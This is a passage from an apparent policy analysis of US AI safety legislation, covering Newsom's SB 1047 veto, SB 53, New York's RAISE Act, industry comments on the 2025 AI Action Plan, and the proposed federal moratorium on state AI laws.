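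On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats, including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Industry Insider's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this intervention in state politics unusual. The eight argued, in a passage quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), that developers could not reasonably control everything users did with their products, and that trying to could violate users' privacy.

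The amendments did not satisfy Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), who wrote to the Assembly's speaker on August 19. They argued that the best defense against biological and chemical weapons was federal control of the materials and equipment needed to make them, and that Californians could still download a dangerous open-source model released in another state. Both points concern how much the bill would have improved safety, which is half of the weighing claim. On the other half, they warned of damage to California's "innovation economy" but named no cure or service that the public would lose. They came closest in a footnote citing an article on AI's potential in health care, but they used it as evidence that large companies might shut out small ones.

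The two also wrote that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, but that AI safety was a matter for Congress.

Nancy Pelosi publicly opposed the bill on August 16. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) quotes her as calling it "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful". Lovely, writing in The American Prospect, found no earlier case of her opposing a fellow Democrat's state bill. Many people suspected that she wanted to weaken Wiener, who hoped to succeed her in Congress and might have had to run against her daughter. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections".

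Lovely also calculated that AI companies, AI investors and other software companies opposed to the bill accounted for $4.2 million of the career donations to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. That total includes gifts from the companies' employees, many of whom probably lived in the members' districts, so it is only weak evidence that money determined the members' position.

### The veto message

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, then raised what he called the key question of whether the law should regulate models by their size and cost or by the risks they pose.

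Governor Newsom's central objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so, and that the bill might make the public feel safer than it was. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

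Newsom made the abundance argument twice in his veto message, both times briefly. He wrote that the bill risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". Near the end, he called for protection against real threats "without unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology to advance the public good". In the first passage, he made the benefit claim and a hedged version of the obstruction claim. In the second, the word "unnecessarily" implies that some loss of benefits might be acceptable. He did not name a benefit, estimate a delay or identify the provision that would cause it.

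Newsom rejected several of the industry's other arguments. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's stated case has some merit. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it. But the bill allowed the Government Operations Agency to update the computing threshold, and a law that misses some dangerous models can be extended to cover them. Extending it would also have increased the burden on innovation, his other main complaint, so the two complaints called for opposite changes. Sen. Scott Wiener's office made this point in its response, saying the veto message claimed the bill went both too far and not far enough.

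Regulating uses also works poorly against the disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. A terrorist will ignore a rule against using AI to make weapons, even though a hospital will obey one about medical AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* argued that developers cannot enforce such restrictions on users once they have built an unsafe system.

Some of Newsom's wording suggests that his office had read letters from Lofgren and Anthropic. His phrase "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety" is identical to one in Lofgren's August 7 letter. He had used her distinction between demonstrable and hypothetical risks in public on September 17, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). His remark that strategies for dealing with catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving" resembles a passage in Anthropic's August letter, although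 Anthropic had drawn a more favorable conclusion from it. The shared language is about evidence and uncertainty, not lost cures or growth.

Lofgren praised the veto the same day, repeating that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

### Other explanations for the veto

Twelve days before the veto, Newsom spoke more bluntly about the economy at a conference run by the software company Salesforce. He worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development and said of California's position, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that". This is the argument about harm to California, where the technology industry also pays for much of the state's budget. In Politico's *How California politics killed a nationally important AI bill* (White and Korte, 2024), the investor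 Kim-Mai Cutler said Newsom was unlikely to defy the industry that causes the largest swings in income tax revenue.

Lobbying is another possible cause. The American Prospect reported that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, and that Y Combinator hired a lobbyist with similar ties. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that the investor Ron Conway, who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, also fought the bill. Conway had given more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. The article also reports that Google and Facebook spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, but that sum covered dozens of bills.

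Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* concluded that Newsom, who was thinking of running for president, could not risk alienating billionaires. Catie Stewart, a former Wiener aide, made a similar argument to Politico. Both sources favored the bill, and neither had direct evidence of Newsom's motives.

Industry opposition was not always enough to get a veto from Newsom. That year he signed a bill restricting "addictive" social media feeds for children over the objections of two industry groups. But he had twice vetoed bills requiring human operators in self-driving trucks, which suggests he was reluctant to constrain new technology well before SB 1047 reached him.

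Newsom may also have had sincere doubts about the drafting. Even Anthropic found parts of the final text ambiguous. But if drafting had been the main problem, his staff could have asked for changes while the bill was in the legislature, and Wiener's office complained that they had not raised these criticisms then.

These explanations are compatible, and Newsom suggested that the decision was close. He told the Los Angeles Times that it was the kind of bill where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was" (*Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

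### What polls found

Public opinion does not explain the veto well, because most polls found clear support for the bill. The exception was a survey that the California Chamber of Commerce promoted just before the Assembly's final vote, in which 46% of 1,005 likely voters opposed SB 1047 and 28% supported it (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*).

The wording explains much of that result. The pollster told respondents that the bill would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and would fine small startups potentially tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". The pollster also warned that companies might leave California, but did not mention catastrophes or safety tests.

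Just before this, respondents had read a version of the benefit claim, which was that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The survey attributed these figures only to "experts". California had roughly 18 million jobs at the time, so 11 million more would have been an increase of about 60%.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors regulation, got very different answers by describing the bill as requiring safety tests and imposing liability for catastrophes. AIPI's *New Poll* found 59% in favor and 20% against, and its *Poll* from early August found 65% in favor and 25% against. In the August survey, only 23% wanted a less strict bill, even after hearing arguments for Anthropic's amendments.

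The fairest test was probably a mid-September poll whose questions AIPI wrote with Dean Ball, a researcher who opposed the bill. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it after reading a short case for each side. The margin narrowed when the pollsters listed prominent people on both sides and their reasons, with 48% agreeing with the supporters and 33% with the opponents.

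Wording also affected views on who should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51% preferred the federal government and 25% the state. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to lead if Congress did not act, and 34% wanted only federal rules. The joint poll's case against the bill was mainly about open-source software, startups and concentrated power, so these results do not show how voters would have weighed safety against delayed cures.

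### California's SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom promised to work with experts on a replacement. The group he appointed included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Politico quoted one of the bill's sponsors as doubting that anything meaningful would come of the effort. The California Governor's Office (2025) released the group's report on June 17, 2025, and Wiener rewrote his bill SB 53 to follow it.

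SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report on each new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects whistleblowers, lets the attorney general seek fines, and revives the plan for CalCompute. The California Governor's Office (2025) also highlighted that the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, which addresses Newsom's earlier complaint about adaptability.

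The largest difference from SB 1047 is that SB 53 does not make developers liable for the harm their models cause. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that Wiener ended one announcement of the bill with the words "No liability". SB 53 also does not forbid companies from releasing a dangerous model. It gives them 15 days to report most incidents, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024.

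The legislature weakened the bill further before passing it. An early version required independent audits from 2030, which Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* linked to the expert group's principle of "trust but verify". The last round of amendments removed the audit requirement, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The amendments also reduced the fines. The California Legislature's (2025) summary of the September 2 text included a duty on operators of computing clusters to collect information about customers, but its summary three days later did not.

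It is only partly clear who asked for these cuts. Adam Billen, who spoke for the bill at a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, said the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported that Anthropic gave technical help and that Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. Wiener's staff declined to tell the newspaper who was behind individual changes.

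Companies that still objected mostly asked for federal rules. OpenAI suggested that developers should be able to meet California's requirements by joining voluntary federal testing or following the European Union's code of practice, according to *It's Round 2 in California*. After the signing, Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said that the federal government should lead and that smart regulation could help "win the AI race", as Lima-Strong reported in *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. These statements make the patchwork argument and the argument about competition with China.

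SB 53 passed its final votes 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). SB 1047 had also passed by large margins, so the main difference between the two years was the governor's decision.

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 also applied to SB 53. The new law identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small, specialized model can be dangerous and still fall outside the law, and the duties do not depend on whether anyone uses the model in a high-risk setting. Newsom could reply that a law that imposes liability needs a more precise threshold than one that mainly gathers information. Even so, the objection cannot have been decisive by itself. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) presented the law as a way to strengthen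 the state's ability to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, this version prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors opposed it, and industry-funded super PACs later spent heavily against its sponsor, Alex Bores. Governor Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines by 90%, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

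| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act after Hochul's changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days in most cases | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

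Illinois went further than either state on audits. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Connecticut's governor signed another AI law, SB 5, although a trade group had asked for a veto.

California also returned to the subject in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, first said that AI could improve people's lives, then argued that it needed effective guardrails.

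### Did the argument lose force?

Supporters of these laws typically accepted the benefit claim, as McNerney did. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its July 2025 analysis of SB 53 that a frontier model "could help cure disease or design the next pandemic". The new bills made the obstruction claim harder to support. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident takes some staff time, but it is difficult to explain how either would delay a medicine. A ban on releasing a risky model could delay one if the model were useful for research and the developer could not show that it was safe.

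The abundance argument therefore applied best to the provisions that California and New York dropped, as one would expect if the argument had limited what could pass. But those provisions also exposed companies to the largest legal costs, and the industry wrote much more about liability than about lost benefits in its letters. Anthropic wanted less prescriptive rules because it thought they would work better. The known history of the amendments is not enough to separate these motives.

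The return of audits in 2026 is evidence that state safety laws have not grown steadily weaker. Illinois legislators passed an audit requirement that begins in 2028, even though audits cost more than disclosures and SB 53's sponsors had dropped an audit requirement that would not have started until 2030.

In both California and New York, legislators passed the stricter version and the governor blocked it. If fear of losing AI's benefits shaped these laws, it probably did so mainly through the two governors, who also had to consider their state economies, donors and political futures.

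## What did companies ask of the 2025 AI Action Plan, and what did they get on state laws?

While legislators in California and New York were working on these laws, AI companies were asking the federal government to override them. On February 6, 2025, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) gave them a formal opportunity to do so. The foundation was collecting advice on a national AI Action Plan for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Replies were due by March 15 and could be at most 15 pages long.

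On January 20, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Three days later he ordered his staff to write a plan for sustaining America's "AI dominance". In its request for comments on the plan, the National Science Foundation wrote that Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate in AI", and that the plan should keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from doing the same. The government had accepted the obstruction claim, at least for federal rules, before anyone replied.

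The Trump administration had not yet taken a position on state laws. Its request for comments on the plan listed about 20 topics, from computer chips to export controls, but not state laws. Companies still had good reason to raise the subject themselves, because states were the most likely source of binding safety rules after Biden's executive order on AI was revoked.

### Who replied

NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies, posted 10,068 of them after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones. The White House (2025) took this volume as a sign of Americans' "deep interest" in the future of AI. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), found that about 93% of the replies came from individuals. Around 95% of the individuals' replies were about copyright, and more than 90% were very short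 and negative.

The think tank selected the 721 replies from organizations that it considered most likely to contain real policy ideas, and used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them. About one in eight concerned gathering evidence of AI's risks. Frontier developers tended to avoid that subject and concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and international policy.

For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 replies closely, including 16 from large technology companies and four from venture capital investors or their representatives. They also used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify every reply by type of organization and outlook on AI. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 99% of the organization types and 85% of the outlooks. The final dataset had 16 replies from large technology companies, 249 from smaller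 ones and their investors, and 9,318 from everyone else, whom the researchers called civil society. They discarded another 485 replies as vague, unserious or off topic.

They concluded from the close reading that federal preemption was a "defining fault line" between industry and civil society, since the model did not classify replies by their position on preemption. The model's counts are less useful for tracing the abundance argument because the model was instructed to label replies about boosting productivity and replies about competing with China alike as "accelerationist", and to count industry trade groups as civil society.

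### OpenAI's "freedom to innovate"

OpenAI (2025) sent its proposals on March 13 and put state laws first, under the heading "Preemption: Ensuring the Freedom to Innovate". It suggested that AI companies and the government form a voluntary partnership overseen by the Commerce Department. Participating companies would keep officials informed about their models' abilities and risks. The government could set up testing on secure federal sites, coordinate technical standards and share classified intelligence about threats.

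In return, OpenAI wanted "relief" from the 781 AI bills that it said state legislators had introduced that year. Most state bills never pass, and OpenAI's specific request was much narrower than that figure implies. It asked for liability protections for participating companies, including preemption of state rules "that focus on frontier model security". Its only example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier.

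The exchange strongly favored the companies. They would join this partnership on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", so a developer could have escaped a state's legal duty to test its models by joining a program that did not require testing. OpenAI wrote elsewhere that developers should follow "common-sense technical standards" and face consequences if they did not, but its proposal included no way to enforce this. In 2024 it had opposed SB 1047 partly because it thought the federal government should regulate frontier AI, but now it wanted to remove the state rules without asking for binding federal ones.

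OpenAI wrote that AI would "scale human ingenuity" and could greatly increase productivity over the next decade. It added that more than 400 million people already used ChatGPT, and that the cost of a given level of AI capability fell about tenfold every 12 months. It connected these benefits to regulation by arguing that "freedom of intelligence", the freedom to use and benefit from advanced AI, needed protection from both autocratic governments and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". OpenAI repeated this argument in its summary for a general audience.

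This is a clear obstruction claim, but OpenAI did not name a law that would do this or explain how. It could have used its own figures to estimate the cost of a delay. If prices fall tenfold a year, a law that set the whole field back by a month would leave users paying about a fifth more at any given time. That would be a real loss, which one could compare with the harm the law might prevent. But OpenAI did not say how long a delay any state law would cause.

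OpenAI came closest to explaining how state laws could reduce AI's benefits when it listed China's advantages. It warned there that state laws might limit the training data available to American entrepreneurs and make AI less useful to consumers. Privacy or copyright laws could do that. Laws on frontier model security would be much less likely to, because they mostly require safety plans, tests and reports, yet these were the only state laws that OpenAI specifically asked to be exempt from. OpenAI cited AI's value for health care, education and science in support of a different request, for the right to train models on copyrighted works.

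OpenAI also argued that a patchwork of state rules risked "bogging down innovation" and weakening America's lead. It warned that Chinese companies would benefit from state laws because states could enforce them more easily against American companies. That may be true, but the advantage would be only as large as the cost of complying, which OpenAI did not estimate.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress", so the White House could support the request but could not grant it.

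### Google, investors and trade groups

Google made a more complete version of the abundance argument in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025), writing that AI could revolutionize health care, speed up scientific discovery and transform the economy. It complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and often ignored the harm misguided regulation can do. Google asked the administration to support preempting state laws that affect frontier models, because fragmented rules "would slow the development of AI". It wanted a single national framework focused on national security instead.

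Google made all three steps of the argument but did not estimate the costs it accused others of ignoring. It also wrote that a potential lack of new energy supply was "the core constraint" on expanding AI infrastructure in the near term. If so, building power plants and transmission lines would probably have sped up AI's benefits much more than removing state safety laws would.

In *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), Andreessen Horowitz asked for the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI models and for states to police "harmful conduct within their borders". The firm wrote that AI could improve education, modernize transportation and help doctors create new medicines. It connected these benefits to state laws through startups, arguing that rules on how to develop models would leave startups with no lawyer on staff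 unable to compete. It wanted governments to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection instead, and to fill any gaps.

As in 2024, this argument depended on larger companies not delivering the same benefits. Ramaswamy and colleagues exaggerated when they claimed that "all of the recent, cutting edge products in AI have come from startups". That same week, Google cited the Nobel Prize that leaders of its DeepMind laboratory had shared for using AI to predict protein structures, which is directly useful in drug research.

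Meta's main concern was open-source AI. According to Carvão and colleagues, Meta argued that open models lower prices and let developers use AI without the computing power to train a large model themselves. It also asked for federal preemption to avoid an "unworkable regulatory environment". But Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that Meta devoted most of its submission to defending open-source models and warned in particular against export controls. Those are federal rules, so preempting state laws would not affect them. Platformer also noted that the word "safety" did not appear in the submission.

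The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) predicted that AI would drive growth and improve Americans' health. According to Carvão and colleagues, it also argued that 98% of small businesses were using some kind of AI tool and that businesses grew faster when they adopted AI. The 98% figure does not help the case for preemption, because state laws cannot have done much to keep AI from small businesses if nearly all of them were already using it.

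Other groups relied more on the patchwork argument. The Business Software Alliance warned that separate rules from federal agencies and all 50 states would confuse companies, and asked for one "harmonized, flexible, and workable standard". True Ventures, a venture capital firm, objected to a "50-state AI regulatory morass". It called algorithmic impact assessments, in which companies study how an AI system might harm people, a "gut punch to startups". Such assessments are typical of laws on discrimination, like Colorado's, and much less common in laws about catastrophes.

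In the passages that Carvão and colleagues quote, Johnson & Johnson asked only for "voluntary—rather than compulsory" standards to speed up the use of AI in health care, though it was probably better placed than any AI company to describe a treatment that regulation had delayed. The software company ServiceNow used the same phrase, so the two may have worked from a shared draft.

The table lists the benefits each group promised, what it requested, and what it proposed to do in exchange, or in place of state rules.

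| Submission | Benefits promised | Relief sought from state laws | Offered in return or as a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Productivity, cheaper AI, scientific discovery | Preemption of frontier model security laws | Voluntary cooperation with federal testing |
| Google | Health care, science, economic growth | Preemption of laws affecting frontier models | A national framework focused on security |
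| Andreessen Horowitz | Medicines, education, transportation | Federal lead on regulating models | Enforcement of existing laws against misuse |
| Meta | Cheaper AI, wider access | Preemption | Open models for government use |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Growth, health, help for small businesses | Preemption | Voluntary standards based on risk |
| General Catalyst Institute | Growth of startups, national resilience | A national standard that preempts state laws | Training programs and close cooperation with government |
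| Anthropic | Economic gains from very powerful AI | None among its main recommendations | Security testing, mandatory if evidence of critical risks emerged |

Businesses also tend to cite less evidence than other commenters. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Citations are an imperfect measure, because a company's experience of complying with a law can also be good evidence, but neither OpenAI nor Google described any such experience in its arguments for preemption.

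### Submissions that took a different view

Anthropic made one of the boldest claims about AI's benefits, but preemption was not among its main requests. It expected AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. In its submission of March 6, Anthropic (2025) proposed actions to ensure that America "maximally benefits" from advanced AI. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* (2025), an online summary, lists the company's priorities as government testing of models, export controls, security at AI laboratories, energy, government use of AI and better monitoring of the economy.

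Anthropic wanted the country to build 50 gigawatts of power capacity for AI. It also wrote, as Carvão and colleagues quote it, that developers "should be required to test their systems" if there was evidence of critical national security risks. So a company can expect enormous benefits from AI and still consider electricity and security more urgent than state laws.

Microsoft and IBM are harder to classify. Carvão and colleagues describe a general industry preference for preemption, but the passages they quote from these two companies concern trust, documentation and voluntary standards. Meyer also observed that the largest companies did not all want the same things from the plan (*American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, 2025).

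Some organizations defended the states' role. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that state legislatures had begun to address fairness in AI. Carvão and colleagues found that civil society groups tended to welcome local experiments in regulation, which preemption would restrict.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights challenged the obstruction claim, arguing that AI could not deliver the outcomes people wanted unless it was trustworthy, safe, effective and fair. Wiener had similarly argued about SB 1047 that safeguards help bring about AI's benefits. Microsoft partly agreed, calling trust a prerequisite for wide adoption, though it preferred to build it through voluntary measures. The argument works best for rules that people know about and that make AI more reliable. A badly designed rule could add costs without increasing trust.

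Others disputed the claimed benefits. The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) agreed with the White House that good policy could bring a "brighter future", but argued that the country was not heading for one because AI was "fundamentally insecure and unreliable". Carvão and colleagues also describe 463 replies, most of them without detailed proposals, that strongly opposed the direction of AI development. Many of the respondents considered AI overhyped and economically harmful, and few acknowledged any benefits.

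### What the plan said about state laws

The White House published the plan on July 23, three weeks after the Senate voted to drop the moratorium on state AI laws. The plan did not preempt any state law. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explained that the plan was an advisory document without the force of law and did not set legislative priorities. Trump issued three executive orders alongside it, on "woke AI", data center permits and technology exports, but none on state AI laws.

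In the plan's strongest measure on state laws, the White House told the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, to work with agencies that had discretionary funding for AI. These agencies were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when making funding decisions, and to limit funding if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness" of that funding. The IAPP thought it unclear whether this covered any existing program, but expected that it could serve as a warning to state legislators.

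Read literally, this instruction would have had little effect on frontier safety laws, because a Californian university can use a federal grant for cancer research just as effectively whether or not OpenAI has to publish a safety plan. A broader reading would have put real pressure on states, but it would also have somewhat reduced AI's benefits, since the government would be withholding money meant for AI projects. Either way, developers would still have had to obey the state law until the legislature repealed it.

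The White House also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to evaluate whether state AI regulations interfered with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. That law covers services such as telephones and broadcasting, and it is not obvious how a safety plan for an AI model could interfere with them. TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, later argued that the FCC "lacks the statutory authority to preempt state AI laws". Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted in Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan*, called the administration's approach to preemption "probably illegal". But he said officials might read the instructions narrowly and look only for real conflicts between state laws and federal programs.

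In the plan, the White House wrote that the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that were not unduly restrictive to innovation, but it did not define "prudent". The word "unduly", like "unnecessarily" in Newsom's veto message, implies that some loss of innovation can be acceptable. SB 53 would have had a good case for being prudent because it was a disclosure law, while the original RAISE Act's ban on releasing risky models would have been easier to attack. The plan did not stop either state from enacting its law later that year.

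### Did the submissions shape the plan?

The plan's general preference for less regulation is weak evidence that companies influenced it, because the administration had announced that preference before asking for comments. In February, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In March, months before the plan came out, Platformer wrote that officials had already made clear which proposals they would accept.

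Companies also borrowed the administration's language. OpenAI opened with quotations from Trump's January order and Vance's speech, and Google quoted Vance on the need to "catch lightning in a bottle". OpenAI and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce both repeated the order's phrase about promoting "human flourishing". When a submission and the plan contain the same words, both may have taken them from the order.

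The passages on state laws are more informative, since neither that order nor the request for comments had mentioned such laws. Companies asked for federal action against state laws in March, and the plan included some in July, but the details do not match well. OpenAI and Google asked for preemption, and only of laws on frontier models. The White House proposed funding pressure and an FCC review, both aimed at state AI regulation in general. Andreessen Horowitz wanted states to police harmful conduct and leave model development alone, but the plan's test was how much a state law restricted innovation, whether it regulated conduct or development.

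The IAPP compared the plan with 755 comments from organizations and academics. It listed the measures on state laws among the plan's new ideas, which seemed to come mainly from the administration, and connected the funding measure to the debate in Congress over the moratorium. This makes the written submissions a less likely source of the measures. Companies may still have influenced them, because they took part in that debate and could speak to officials privately.

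Some matches between companies' requests and the plan would have occurred by chance. More than 700 organizations submitted nearly 5,000 recommendations, so almost any plan would have matched at least one request from many of them. After the plan came out, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, including those on energy and government use of AI, but many other organizations had asked for the same things.

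The plan's omission of copyright is evidence that neither the number of people commenting nor the companies' money guaranteed results. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who replied were worried about copyright, while OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted the right to train models on copyrighted works. The IAPP found no mention of copyright in the plan, although Trump took a position close to the companies' in the speech announcing it.

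Research on other federal decisions also gives reasons for caution. Tran and colleagues cite findings that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final federal rules. They also cite an analysis of 854 rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may mention a comment mainly to show a court that they considered it. These studies cover binding rules, which agencies must by law consider comments on, so they are only a rough guide to an advisory plan. A draft that changed after the submissions arrived, or a credible account from an official who worked on the plan, would be better evidence of influence.

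Even if industry influenced these passages, the abundance argument may not have been the reason. The White House titled the plan *Winning the Race*, referring to competition with other countries, and OpenAI argued for preemption mainly by citing China and the patchwork of state rules. The plan's test of whether a law unduly restricts innovation is consistent with any of these arguments.

The industry kept asking for preemption after the plan came out. Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025) reported that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the R Street Institute and the Consumer Technology Association all repeated the request when OSTP asked in the autumn which regulations were holding back AI. The Chamber's October letter said AI could boost US economic growth by 10% to 20% over the next decade if regulation was "open, adaptive", and listed the patchwork of state laws as its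 first concern. Trump returned to the idea of using federal funding against state laws in his executive order that December.

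## Why did the ten-year moratorium fail in the Senate?

Two months after companies sent the White House their proposals, House Republicans wrote a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the year's main tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Rep. Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text on May 11, 2025. The ban would have applied to any state or local law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*.

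Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had proposed a similar "learning period" the year before. *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium* (Lichfield, 2025) points out that Thierer's version mostly concerned rules on AI developers, such as licensing schemes and new regulatory agencies. The House version was much broader.

The committee approved its part of the bill 29 to 24 on May 14, with Democrats united against it. Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) reports that the committee first rejected an amendment by Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, to remove the moratorium. The full House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22.

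IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* describes two late changes to the House text. One exempted state laws that imposed criminal penalties, and the other limited the moratorium to AI "entered into interstate commerce". The second change probably made little difference, since almost every commercial AI product crosses state lines.

### Which laws would it have blocked?

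Under the moratorium, states could still have passed AI laws but could not have enforced them. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, by Sen. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, lists dozens of laws that would have become unenforceable. They include Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, Utah's requirement that some businesses tell customers when they are dealing with AI, and local bans on software that landlords use to set rents. The list also includes privacy laws in 17 states that let people opt out of automated profiling, laws that let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and rules on how state agencies buy AI. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 laws that the moratorium would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

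The moratorium's main exemption was for general laws. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that a state could still enforce a requirement that applied equally to non-AI systems with comparable functions. For example, states could still have enforced a ban on deceptive advertising against AI companies, but not a disclosure rule written only for chatbots.

Safety laws for frontier models were a small part of what the moratorium would have blocked. California had not yet passed SB 53, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act while the Senate was considering the moratorium, which would have made both laws unenforceable from the start. But Lichfield found that most state AI laws and bills governed how people use AI, not how companies develop it. He compared them to speed limits, which do not regulate what carmakers build.

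In March, OpenAI had asked for relief only from state rules on frontier model security. The moratorium before Congress would have blocked nearly all state rules specific to AI, so its supporters had to defend blocking many laws that had nothing to do with frontier models.

### How broadband money became involved

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The Senate's Byrd Rule requires everything in such a bill to directly concern the budget, and an official called the parliamentarian advises on what qualifies. The House had attached the moratorium to $500 million for modernizing government computer systems. Americans for Tax Reform supported the policy in *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium* but thought the House version was unlikely to survive this review.

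Sen. Ted Cruz of Texas, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a new version on June 5 that turned the ban into a condition on a grant. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reported that it offered $500 million for AI infrastructure through BEAD, a federal program that pays for broadband in places that lack it. Only states that paused their AI regulations were eligible.

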